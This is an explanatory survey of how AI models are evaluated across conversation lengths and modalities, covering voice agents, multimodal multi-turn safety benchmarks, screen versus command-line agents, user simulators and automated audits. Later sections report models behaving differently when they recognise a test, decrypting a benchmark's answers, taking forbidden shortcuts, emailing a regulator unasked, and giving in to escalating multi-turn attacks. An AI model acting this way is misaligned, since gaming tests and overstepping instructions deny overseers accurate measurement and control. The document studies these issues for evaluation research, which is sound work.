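With so few tasks, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but xAI's 18-point loss with varied accents is large. The accents were synthetic, so the loss may differ for real speakers. Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out, and couldn't open the account. One wrong letter can therefore make the whole task fail, which rarely happens with typed input.

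The models also handled interruptions very differently. OpenAI's model almost always responded when it should, but it also reacted to nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" or remark to someone else in the room. xAI's model ignored more than half of these sounds but cut in on callers about 84 times per 100 turns.

Newer voice models still have trouble with background speech. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 voice systems in September on 100 calls to an electricity company, with two to four requests per call. Grok Voice completed 44.7% of its calls, Gemini 3.8 Live 40.1% and GPT-Live 1 39.2%, differences small enough to be due to chance. The researchers deliberately picked difficult calls, so these figures can't be compared with those from *τ-Voice*.

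Across all systems, agents completed 38.7% of calls without background noise, 41.4% with street noise, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. The researchers mixed in all three sounds at the same average level, so loudness can't explain the difference. Agents took the television for the caller, answered it or broke off their own replies. Some of the test software had noise reduction switched off, and a different configuration might do better. (The researchers work for Veris AI, which also ran the simulated services.)

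Of the 2,072 calls that the simulated callers considered successful, 54% failed the check of what the agent had said and done. The callers couldn't make this check themselves because they only heard the agent.

Few such tests yet use real speakers. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only human recordings, with natural hesitations and self-corrections, for tasks that require several tool calls. The best of six systems, GPT-Realtime, succeeded on 60% of first attempts. All the systems had trouble when speakers corrected themselves, as in "book it for Tuesday, no, Wednesday". Because changes of mind also mislead models in text, typed versions of the same requests would be needed to tell how much of the trouble comes from speech.

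*IHBench* (2026) points out that earlier interruption tests mostly measure whether a voice agent stops talking, and how fast. A caller who interrupts the agent to correct a date in an insurance claim also needs it to use the new date and continue with the right step of the claim.

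## Images and screens in multi-step interactions

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a safety test in which both the images and the earlier messages matter. In one example, a user sends a photo of people on a cliff, asks how close each of them is to the edge, and then asks which part of the rock could give way under a person's weight. A hiker might ask the last question for safety, but in this conversation it is alarming. The photo and each question are harmless alone, so a model can notice the danger only by combining the picture with the whole conversation.

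### Pictures and their descriptions

The test has two kinds of harmful dialogue, each with three user messages. In one, the user's harmful aim emerges gradually, as in the cliff example. In the other, the user states the aim at the start and then asks questions that sound innocent. Each harmful dialogue is paired with a harmless one about the same picture. The test also has text-only versions, in which a language model replaced the picture with a description of the scene. GPT-5-mini rated how safely a model handled the harmful dialogues and how helpful it was in the harmless ones, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

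Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.2 90B got higher safety ratings with the picture than with the description, whether the user's aim emerged gradually or was stated at the start. LLaVA-7B did slightly better with the picture when the aim emerged gradually, but worse when the user stated it at the start. In harmless dialogues where the user stated the aim at the start, Claude Opus 4.5 was also clearly less helpful with the picture. The picture may therefore have made Claude Opus 4.5 more cautious in general rather than better at spotting danger.

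Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, found mostly the opposite. They replaced the images in an older set of single harmful requests with detailed descriptions. All the models they compared gave safer answers to the descriptions, except Llama 3.2 90B, which was more cautious with pictures in both studies. This suggests that the direction of the effect depends partly on the model.

The effect of replacing an image with a text description also depends on what the description contains. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested models on requests about everyday situations and found that descriptions didn't help two of three models and helped the third only slightly. The danger was often in a small visual detail that the description left out. The descriptions in *MTMCS-Bench*, by contrast, were meant to include whatever mattered for safety, so the model had less to notice for itself.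 Unlike typed text and an image of the same text, a scene and its description never have exactly the same content, so a difference in safety between them may come from the difference in content.

Some studies compare different requests instead of text and image versions of the same request. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), models gave unsafe answers to 47% of requests whose risk was mainly in the text and 32% of those whose risk was mainly in the image. The paper concludes that models' safety decisions still depend mostly on text. But the gap may also come from other differences between the requests, or from models giving harmless answers because they missed what the image showed.

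### Longer dialogues about an image

The main experiment in *SafeMT* varied the length of the dialogue. Zhu and colleagues collected 2,000 harmful requests with images and built four dialogues around each request, which were 2, 4, 6 and 8 exchanges long. An exchange is one user message and one reply. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the tested model's answer was unsafe.

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) later used the same benchmark to test a training method. During training, a second model reads each reply and writes the next user message to exploit the reply's weaknesses. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The first row is calculated from the published results for all 17 models in the original study, and the last two rows come from *SaFeR-Steer*.

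| Model | Single request | 2 exchanges | 4 exchanges | 6 exchanges | 8 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 19.0 | 33.2 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 35.8 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 42.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.4 | 42.4 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | – | 25.6 | 41.9 | 38.4 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training | – | 6.2 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 20.8 |

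On average, unsafe answers increase most over the first four exchanges. The input never exceeded 4,096 tokens, so an overfull context can't explain the increase. The rate doesn't always rise with length, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the most unsafe answers after four exchanges and fewer after eight. Training lowered its rate at every length, by 19 points at two exchanges but only 13 at eight.

The rise in the table can't be attributed to length alone, because adversarial pressure also grows with length in these dialogues. The dialogues use known techniques for weakening a model's refusals, which the single requests mostly lack. Other models wrote the earlier replies, and the researchers edited out refusals, so a longer dialogue gives the tested model more examples of an assistant cooperating. With length fixed at four exchanges, Qwen2-VL-72B gave unsafe answers in 21% to 39% of dialogues, depending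 on the technique.

"Unsafe" is also a broad label. It includes any answer about health, money or law without a disclaimer that it isn't professional advice. Every model failed on more than 65% of the requests for financial advice, but many of these failures may be missing disclaimers. The dialogues have no text-only version, so the experiment can't show whether unsafe answers increase faster with images.

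Hu and colleagues also built their own benchmark of 3,227 dialogues with up to ten exchanges. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got a safety score of 56.2% on single requests and 24.7% on these dialogues. After training, it scored 87.9% and 64.9% respectively. The researchers acknowledge that the drop reflects both the greater length of the dialogues and attacks that get stronger as they go on.

The pass mark changes too. The judge rates each reply from −3 to 3. A single reply passes only with a 3, and a dialogue passes if its replies average at least 2.8. In a dialogue with six replies, only one may fall short of the top rating, and only by one point. Suppose every reply has a 56.2% chance of a 3 and otherwise gets a 2, independently of the others. The share of six-reply dialogues that pass is then

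0.562^6 + 6 × 0.562^5 × 0.438 = 18%

This model would score 56% on single requests and 18% on dialogues without its replies getting worse during a dialogue. The actual dialogue score is higher, at 24.7%, perhaps because many dialogues open with harmless messages. The drop of more than 30 points between single requests and dialogues is therefore weak evidence that replies get worse.

Comparisons within the dialogue test avoid this problem. Fine-tuning the smaller 3B model on single requests raised its score from 12.6% to 21.8%, and fine-tuning it on dialogues raised it to 41.6%. Whatever makes the test hard, training on dialogues evidently helped the model do better on this kind of test.

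### Screenshots, text and commands

An agent that has to rename three tracks in a sound editor can look at screenshots and click as a person would. It can also read a structured description of the window, such as the accessibility tree (the list of buttons, fields and labels that programs provide for screen readers), or send commands directly to the program.

When the first results on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, came out in 2024, agents working from screenshots struggled to click precisely and performed far worse than agents with task-specific commands (Aggarwal and Welleck, *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, 2026). But by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0% of the tasks in the current version, OSWorld-Verified (Yutori, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, 2026). The leaderboard lists it among models that get no accessibility tree and can't write code to control the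 computer.

In some current tests, agents do better with the screen than with commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs, with the same instructions, starting states and final checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by the three models tested in both conditions.

| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
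| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |

Most of this gap probably has little to do with how the models take in information. GPT-5.5, which was tested only with commands, completed 48.2% of the tasks. After the researchers repaired missing or faulty commands, success with commands rose to 69.3%. They used the final checks to decide what to repair, so this figure is an upper limit and can't be fairly compared with the score for the screen. In a sample of 80 failed runs with commands, 94% failed mainly because the commands didn't provide what the task required. When agents using the screen failed, it was more often because they carried out the wrong sequence of operations or couldn't find the right control.

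Switching between the screen and commands therefore changes what an agent can do as well as what it perceives, and which works better depends on the program. GPT-5.4 completed 61% of the spreadsheet tasks on screen and none with commands, but did slightly better with commands in a program for making games.

Aggarwal and Welleck gave Gemini Flash models four kinds of task, such as finding a way through a 3D scene, and let them act through either a screen or text commands, with the same operations available in both. With the screen, the models scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher on two kinds of task and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower on the other two. But the models presumably had to look at the scenes in either case, so this mainly compares two ways of acting. It doesn't test whether a picture of a window is harder to understand than a text description of it.

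Scoring can also favour one interface. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested command-line coding agents on the OSWorld-Verified tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of them, compared with 78.7% through the screen. An audit of the command-line results raised its score to 71.8% and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 49.9% to 68.5%. Most of the screen's apparent advantage disappeared, though a similar audit might have raised the screen scores too.

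Models usually finish tasks faster with commands than with the screen. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task with commands and 622 seconds with the screen. The gap was smaller in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where the same model took 209 seconds with commands and 245 seconds with the screen on tasks adapted from *OpenComputer*.

### What happens to old screenshots

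A screen agent normally gets a new screenshot after each action. If each screenshot takes 1,500 tokens (the real number depends on the model and the image size), a 300-step run produces 450,000 tokens of images, more than twice the size of a 200,000-token context window. The harness therefore has to remove old images, much as context compaction replaces old text.

Aggarwal and Welleck drop the oldest ten screenshots whenever the context reaches twenty, but keep the text. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) also keeps at most twenty screenshots. By step 300, such an agent has no screenshots from the first 280 steps and has to rely on the text it wrote at the time. An agent that reads short text results could keep many more of them, so a long run can widen the gap between screen-based and text-based agents even if the model interprets every screenshot correctly.

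*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested how the number of earlier screenshots affects agents small enough to run on a user's own machine. Agents given no earlier screenshots often got stuck in loops because they couldn't tell whether their last action had worked. Adding one earlier screenshot helped greatly, and further ones helped less.

*Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3.8 Flash Next, which attempted 55 tasks three times for each number of screenshots tested. Its average score was 76.9 with only the current screenshot, 84.9 with three, and about 82.5 with four, five or ten. The small decline after three may be due to chance, since 2.4 points is little more than one task. When the number of screenshots was fixed, a mix of recent and older ones worked better than only the most recent. The agent kept the full text of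 the run throughout, so these results don't show what happens when both images and text are removed.

A summary of earlier images can omit details that the agent needs. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives computer agents images of the user's surroundings that change during the task. In one run, an agent that had only a summary of the earlier images kept searching for spinach and saved neither of the recipes the user wanted. With all the images, it switched to peas at step 9 and saved both.

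Keeping more images can also shorten a run and save tokens. In *When History Is Multimodal* (2026), an agent searched the web to answer difficult research questions. Giving it an image of its older history added context for each reply but cut the number of turns by 17% and the total tokens by 20%, presumably because the agent repeated less work. Accuracy rose only from 62.9% to 64.0%.

The form of input also changes the number of steps. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that, on 45 phone tasks chosen to suit commands, agents with commands took an average of 10.7 steps and screen agents took 18.6. A cap of 15 steps would stop many more screen agents than agents with commands, and this would account for part of the difference in their scores.

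The amount of work in a step can vary. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 steps per task when it could perform one action at a time. When it could send several actions together, it took 161 steps but made almost 600 tool calls, and its completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%. Both setups had a limit of 500 steps, so the second allowed far more actions. Batching also means fewer screenshots, so the agent may take longer to notice a mistake.

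Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified but at best 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which typically take a person about 1.6 hours. This drop can't be attributed to screenshots, because both benchmarks use them and the long tasks are also more complicated. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents mostly handled the controls well but forgot conditions, missed messages that arrived during the task and skipped final checks. The agents also didn't work only through the screen, and GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files.

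### Does the modality gap grow with length?

Testing whether the effect of interaction length depends on modality requires four scores for the same model, covering short and long tasks in each modality. *SafeMT* varies length but has no text version of its dialogues, and *GUI vs. CLI* varies the interface but doesn't separate short runs from long ones. *τ-Voice* includes long phone calls, but different models did its typed and spoken tasks, so it doesn't provide the four scores either.

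Suppose an evaluator does obtain all four scores for a screen agent. These invented success rates are for tasks of 10 and 100 steps.

| | Text | Images | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (10 steps) | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 points |
| Long (100 steps) | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 points |

The interaction is the modality gap in long runs minus the gap in short runs:

(60.6 − 36.6) − (95.1 − 90.4) = 24.0 − 4.7 = 19.3 points

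Greater length lowered the agent's score by 53.8 points with images and 34.5 with text, a difference of 19.3 points. Comparing the loss due to images at the two lengths gives the same difference, which would be zero if images lowered the score by the same number of points at both lengths.

An interaction is harder to measure than a single gap because it combines the chance errors of four scores instead of two. If each score came from a separate set of 100 tasks, the interaction's standard error would be about 8 points.

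The numbers in the table come from a constant chance of failure per step, 0.5% with text and 1% with images, so the 19.3-point interaction doesn't show that images become harder to handle as a run goes on. The gap grows only because the agent has more steps in which to fail. At 1,000 steps, both success rates would be below 1%, the gap would shrink to 0.7 points, and the interaction would be −4 points.

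As in tests with text alone, the evaluator has to look at the failure rate at each stage to find out whether images become harder to handle during a run. If the rate rises with images but stays level with text, problems such as lost screenshots or mistakes are accumulating.

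## How evaluators choose lengths and modalities

Each extra length or modality adds another set of runs. Testing three lengths in each of text, images and speech makes nine combinations, so evaluators usually test only the few most relevant to their question.

### From a claim to a test plan

Suppose a phone company wants to release an assistant that answers questions about bills. Customers can type, call or send a photo of the bill. The company should first state the claim the test must support, for example that the assistant gives a wrong amount in fewer than 1% of conversations. A claim about the percentage of replies would need a different test, because longer conversations contain more replies and would therefore count for more.

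Next, the company needs to know how customers will use the assistant. Records from an earlier assistant can show how long conversations are in each modality. The table has invented figures for typed conversations.

| User turns | Share of conversations | Conversations with a wrong amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 6–50 | 9% | 2% |
| More than 50 | 1% | 10% |

The overall failure rate is the sum of the rates r_k, each multiplied by the share w_k of conversations with that length:

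Σ w_k × r_k = 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.73%

A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about ten long ones, too few to measure their failure rate. The company could instead test 300 conversations of each length and apply the weights afterwards. If it forgot the weights, the average would be 4.2%, almost six times the true rate. (The old records are only a starting point, because customers may give up sooner or persist for longer with a new assistant.)

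Some cases are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, such as a customer who mentions suicide forty messages into a dispute about a bill. Evaluators have to write these cases themselves and should report the results separately, because the share of such cases in the test doesn't reflect how often they happen. Even if a model passes all n independent cases, its true failure rate on them could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so 300 passes are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

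A pilot then helps the company decide how long the test conversations should be. It could run a small set of conversations at 5, 10, 20 and 40 user turns and see at what length the failure rate stops changing, much as evaluators do with token budgets. Small pilots can easily mislead, though. With 100 conversations at each length and a failure rate around 10%, the standard error of the difference between two lengths is about 4 percentage points, so a rate that looks stable may still be rising.

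The last step is to fix the stopping rule before the main test, because a limit chosen afterwards can favour whichever model happens to look good at that length. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) gives an unusually explicit rule. After the first user turn, the conversation continues with a probability of 0.7, which drops by 0.15 after each further turn. The expected length is 2.3 turns, and the actual average was 2.7. Only 15% of conversations should reach a fourth turn (0.7 × 0.55 × 0.4), and none can reach a seventh, because the probability is zero by then. This may be enough for quick questions, but the test would miss any fault that first appears at the tenth turn.

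### Four ways to make a long test

The tester also has to decide where the earlier messages in a long conversation come from.

With a fixed script, the tester writes all the user's messages in advance, so every model gets the same messages but the user can't react to the replies. If the model asks for an account number, the next message may complain about roaming charges. According to *TurnFlow* (2026), most earlier multi-turn tests leave out users who react. This can make a model look steadier than it is. In the sycophancy test by Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in far more often to a user who responded to its replies than to a fixed script.

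The tester can also prefill the model's side of the conversation, often with another model's replies, so that the tested model writes only the last reply. This gives the most control, because the tester can change the length or insert a single mistake without changing anything else. But the tested model then continues from replies it might never have written. If the history shows an assistant agreeing to harmful requests, the test measures what the model does after that agreement, not how often it would agree.

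A live user simulator lets the conversation develop naturally. As *KnowSim* (2026) points out, this makes models harder to compare, because each user message depends on the assistant's previous reply. The test should reward a model that gets better information by asking good questions, but one model may also get an easier user than another by chance.

These three methods require different amounts of computation. In a conversation of twenty exchanges at 200 tokens each, a prefilled history needs one call to the model, which processes about 4,000 tokens. With a fixed script, the model replies twenty times and processes 42,000 tokens in total, including the earlier exchanges it reprocesses for each reply. A live simulator roughly doubles that total.

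The fourth method is to replay a real conversation up to some point and let the tested model take over. The recorded user's next message may not fit the model's reply, so the tester has to stop there or have a simulator continue the conversation. Lim and Neo (2026) used a simulator in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* to test whether coding agents do more than the user asked for. They cut 100 public coding sessions at a natural break. A language model, the auditor, then wrote the user's messages and the tool results for up to three more exchanges. It steered each run towards one of three situations, such as a locked file that the agent needs to edit. With three agents, this made 900 runs.

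To measure realism, a judge compared some of these transcripts with other real sessions and picked the more realistic one in each pair. The continued sessions won 42% of comparisons and the original sessions 43%, while sessions that the auditor invented from scratch won 29%. But the judge also saw the real part of each continued session, so it may have overlooked a short artificial ending. The first two figures come from only ten original sessions.

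Replay requires records and permission to use them, and the records only cover situations that have already come up. These limits matter more than the number of tokens it uses. Lim and Neo's sessions came from Claude Code, so Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro all had to continue another model's work. A random sample would have taken about 30 of the 100 sessions from a single codebase, so the researchers balanced the sample across projects. This gives more variety, but the results no longer reflect how often each kind of session occurs.

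### How simulated users differ from people

In the largest of these comparisons, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The paper compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks about flights and shop orders. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator.

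The highest of the 31 simulator figures exaggerates the typical gap between simulators and people. If every simulator were equivalent to people and ran each task once, chance alone would still put the highest figure about 8 points above the one for people. But the actual gap is 14 points, and most of the general-purpose simulators gave the agent a higher success rate than people did.

Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might only ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, GPT-4o was less likely than people to complain and more likely to suggest another approach.

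A simulated user can also be harder to work with than a real one. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters lowered the agent's success rate below its rate with human users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor instruction-following rather than realism. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, the simulated user could reveal only one detail per message instead of giving everything at once. Whether a simulator makes the agent's success rate too high or too low therefore depends on the simulator and its instructions.

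Better instructions may not easily make simulators more like people. Zhou and colleagues rated each simulator's similarity to people from 0 to 100, based on its style, reactions, ratings of the agent and effect on the success rate. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

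*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) cites studies in which switching simulators changed the ranking of agents, so evaluators cannot assume that a simulator raises every agent's score by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This seems a sensible compromise, although their own participants were paid to play a role and did not risk losing a real flight.

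Evaluators can also test the simulator itself. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) does this in two ways. In one, the simulator gets a real conversation up to some point and writes the customer's next message, which the researchers compare with the real one. In the other, the simulator holds a whole conversation. This reveals more of its faults, such as an unrealistic overall strategy, but the simulated assistant may have caused them.

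### Real recordings and synthetic speech

OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1, its full-duplex voice model, with both real and artificial speech. One set of prompts in the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) comes from users who had agreed to share their voice chats. OpenAI made the other set by generating text from its safety policies and converting it to speech. The table shows safety scores for the six categories that both sets cover, where 1 is the best score. Advanced Voice Mode is the previous system.

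| Category | Real: Advanced Voice Mode | Real: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

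GPT-Live-1's average score across these categories is 4 points higher than the old system's with the real prompts and 22 points higher with the synthetic ones. Neither figure describes everyday use, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts. It built the real set around cases that the old system handled badly, which favours the new model, since even a model that was no better overall would tend to do better on those cases if it had different weaknesses. This advantage makes the new model's lower score on emotional reliance more notable, though OpenAI reports that the drop isn't statistically significant.

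OpenAI calls the two sets complementary. The synthetic prompts cover situations that may rarely appear in real recordings. The real prompts contain more ambiguous requests, longer histories and users who keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe answers. OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 for emotional reliance with synthetic prompts and 0.82 with real ones, which is consistent with this warning. But the two sets differ in topic, difficulty, length and voices, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

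It is also unclear whether the model received audio or a transcript in the test with real prompts. For the synthetic set, OpenAI says it used the speech as audio input. For the real set, it writes, "We then transcribe the audio, generate the model's response, and evaluate that response". The transcript may have been only for the judge, or it may have replaced the recording as the model's input. If it replaced the recording, the test would cover what people say to a voice assistant but not whether the model mishears them or takes their tone and apparent age into account. OpenAI calls both tests "voice-native", which suggests but doesn't confirm that the model received the recordings.

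### Anthropic's tests and automated audits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, covers harmful requests in single messages and in longer conversations. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. A tester who looked only at conversations could have missed the decline.

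Anthropic also varies the system prompt. It tested Claude Opus 5 both without one and on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. These instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests in single messages and in conversations. Anthropic also added a multi-turn test about elections for this model. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its multi-turn tests to reflect new threats and methods of attack, which keeps the tests relevant but can make scores from different dates harder to compare.

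Anthropic uses automated audits to cover more situations. An auditor model puts the tested model into many invented scenarios, and a judge scores its behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 written scenarios. The auditor plays both the user and the tools, so the user's personality and the conversation's length can vary with the scenario. The auditor can also prefill the tested model's replies, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

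Some of Anthropic's tests start from real work. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic based a test of destructive actions on earlier transcripts. According to Lim and Neo, some audits of Claude Mythos 5 began with selected internal coding sessions. Mowshowitz's review in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 still has an automated audit.

Some of these tests use simulated people, which limits what they can establish. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test measured influence on simulated targets rather than real people.

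An audit's turn limit should also depend on its purpose. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, stopped their audits after 30 auditor turns. They used Petri, an open auditing tool. Lim and Neo had adapted the same tool but set a limit of three exchanges. An auditor turn can be a user message or an invented tool result, so 30 auditor turns may include far fewer than 30 user messages.

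Exact reporting matters too. Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, six days after the date of the card.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment which suggests that this effect is large for at least one model. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Peralice calls the work tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. They also don't show how often the model would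 recognise a test without being told.

A model's capability score can also change if it recognises the evaluation. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

Anthropic now looks inside the model, as well as at its words, for signs that it recognises a test. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped something the model did, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

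A model might recognise a longer test more easily, since every invented message or tool result is another chance for something to look wrong. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor continue for 235 turns across several branches of each conversation, then selected the most realistic branch. The selected branches were three to five times as long as ordinary 30-turn audits. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they were no more realistic than the ordinary audits, even though choosing the best of several branches should have helped. The researchers suggest length could be the reason, but the auditor also worked differently in the branched audits. A cleaner test would be to cut the same audits after 10, 20 and 30 turns and have one judge rate every version.

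In Lim and Neo's short continuations, the agent rarely expressed suspicion. It seemed unsure whether the situation was real in 5 of 900 runs, compared with 1 of 100 original sessions. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and inconsistencies have little time to build up over three exchanges.

The modality could also reveal to a model that it is being tested. The listeners in *Beyond the Benchmark* could hear differences between synthetic and real recordings. A tester could check whether models use such clues by playing them the same words in both kinds of recording and comparing their behaviour and any signs that they recognise the test.

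### Realism against control and cost

Realistic tests often give evaluators less control. If the phone company wants to know whether length itself makes its assistant worse, prefilled histories are the better choice, though artificial, because length and content change together in a live conversation. If it wants to know how often customers will get a wrong amount, it needs realistic users, and ideally some real ones.

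Ahlqvist and colleagues measured this trade-off in audits. In their method, the auditor drafts four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks whichever of the draft and its revision looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four winners compete against each other. If each step takes one call, a single auditor turn takes 31 calls.

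This raised the share of comparisons that audits won against real transcripts from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. These rates aren't comparable with Lim and Neo's, because the judges and the real transcripts differed. The audits also followed the researchers' intended scenarios less closely, most of all with GPT-5.5.

A seemingly easier option for coding tests is to run the tested model in a real agent program such as Claude Code. This raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining both methods worked better than either alone.

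Spending about the same amount on 235-turn audits uncovered more concerning behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. Longer audits therefore seem better for finding the worst a model might do, and more realistic ones for estimating what it will do in use. That estimate becomes harder to make with shortcuts if more models react to tests as Fable 5.2 did.

Greater realism also changed which problems the audits found. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing at a company. The realistic audits put the model under less pressure and gave it someone to contact. It raised its concerns internally instead, so its score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits, but it often complied when the realistic ones placed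 the harm inside routine work, so its score rose.

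## Comparing results obtained under different settings

In July 2026, Anthropic published results from two election tests of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic ran both through its API without a system prompt. The model responded harmlessly to all 300 harmful single-turn requests in one test, and responded appropriately throughout 91% of the 120 multi-turn conversations in the other. The 9-point difference doesn't measure the effect of length, because the tasks, the user and the scoring rule also differed.

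The 300 requests follow patterns from real use. The conversations come from twelve scenarios, such as trying to get the model to write code that clones an elected official's voice. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times, varying the user persona and conversation length. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user and escalated step by step, whereas a single request applies pressure only once.

A single response passes if it doesn't facilitate the harm, but a conversation passes only if every reply is appropriate. If a conversation has ten replies that fail independently, a 91% pass rate implies a failure rate of 0.94% per reply. A model with that failure rate would have about a 6% chance of answering 300 single requests without a failure, so the scoring rule alone could just about explain both the 91% pass rate and the 300 clean responses. With five replies per conversation, the failure rate would have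 to be 1.9%, and 300 clean responses would be very unlikely (0.3%), so something else would have to contribute.

Other pairs of tests on the same card show larger gaps. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on single requests about child safety and 86% in conversations. On suicide and self-harm, it scored 99% on single requests and 69% in conversations. Anthropic warns against comparing conversation scores between areas because each area has its own scoring criteria. A higher score on elections than on self-harm, for example, may not mean that the model handles elections better.

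### Differences that can pass for an effect of length

The table lists what else often changes between a short test and a long one, with a control for each.

| What may differ | Control |
|---|---|
| Content | Use the same tasks and information, and add a version with all the user's messages sent at once |
| Place of instructions | Keep the same instructions in the same place, or test each place separately |
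| Strength of the simulated user | Fix the kinds of message in advance and include a neutral user |
| Judge | Use one judge throughout and compare it with people in each setting |
| Early stopping | Run every conversation to its planned length and report those that end early |
| Scoring over replies | Apply the same rule to the same number of replies |

What the user says can account for most of an apparent effect of conversation length. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues on harmless requests that look harmful, GPT-5.4 provided 31% of the information the user needed when it saw only the request, and 65% over a conversation in which the user explained the purpose. It provided 63% when the request and the purpose came in one message, and 43% over a conversation without any explanation.

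*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) keeps the harmful aim constant, and either states it in full in one query or has a simulated user pursue it over a conversation. All three models responded more harmfully in the conversation. But the single query makes the aim explicit, which may make it easier to refuse. Sending all the conversation's messages at once, like the Concat condition for split instructions, would help to separate the effect of spreading the request over several turns from the effect of stating the aim explicitly.

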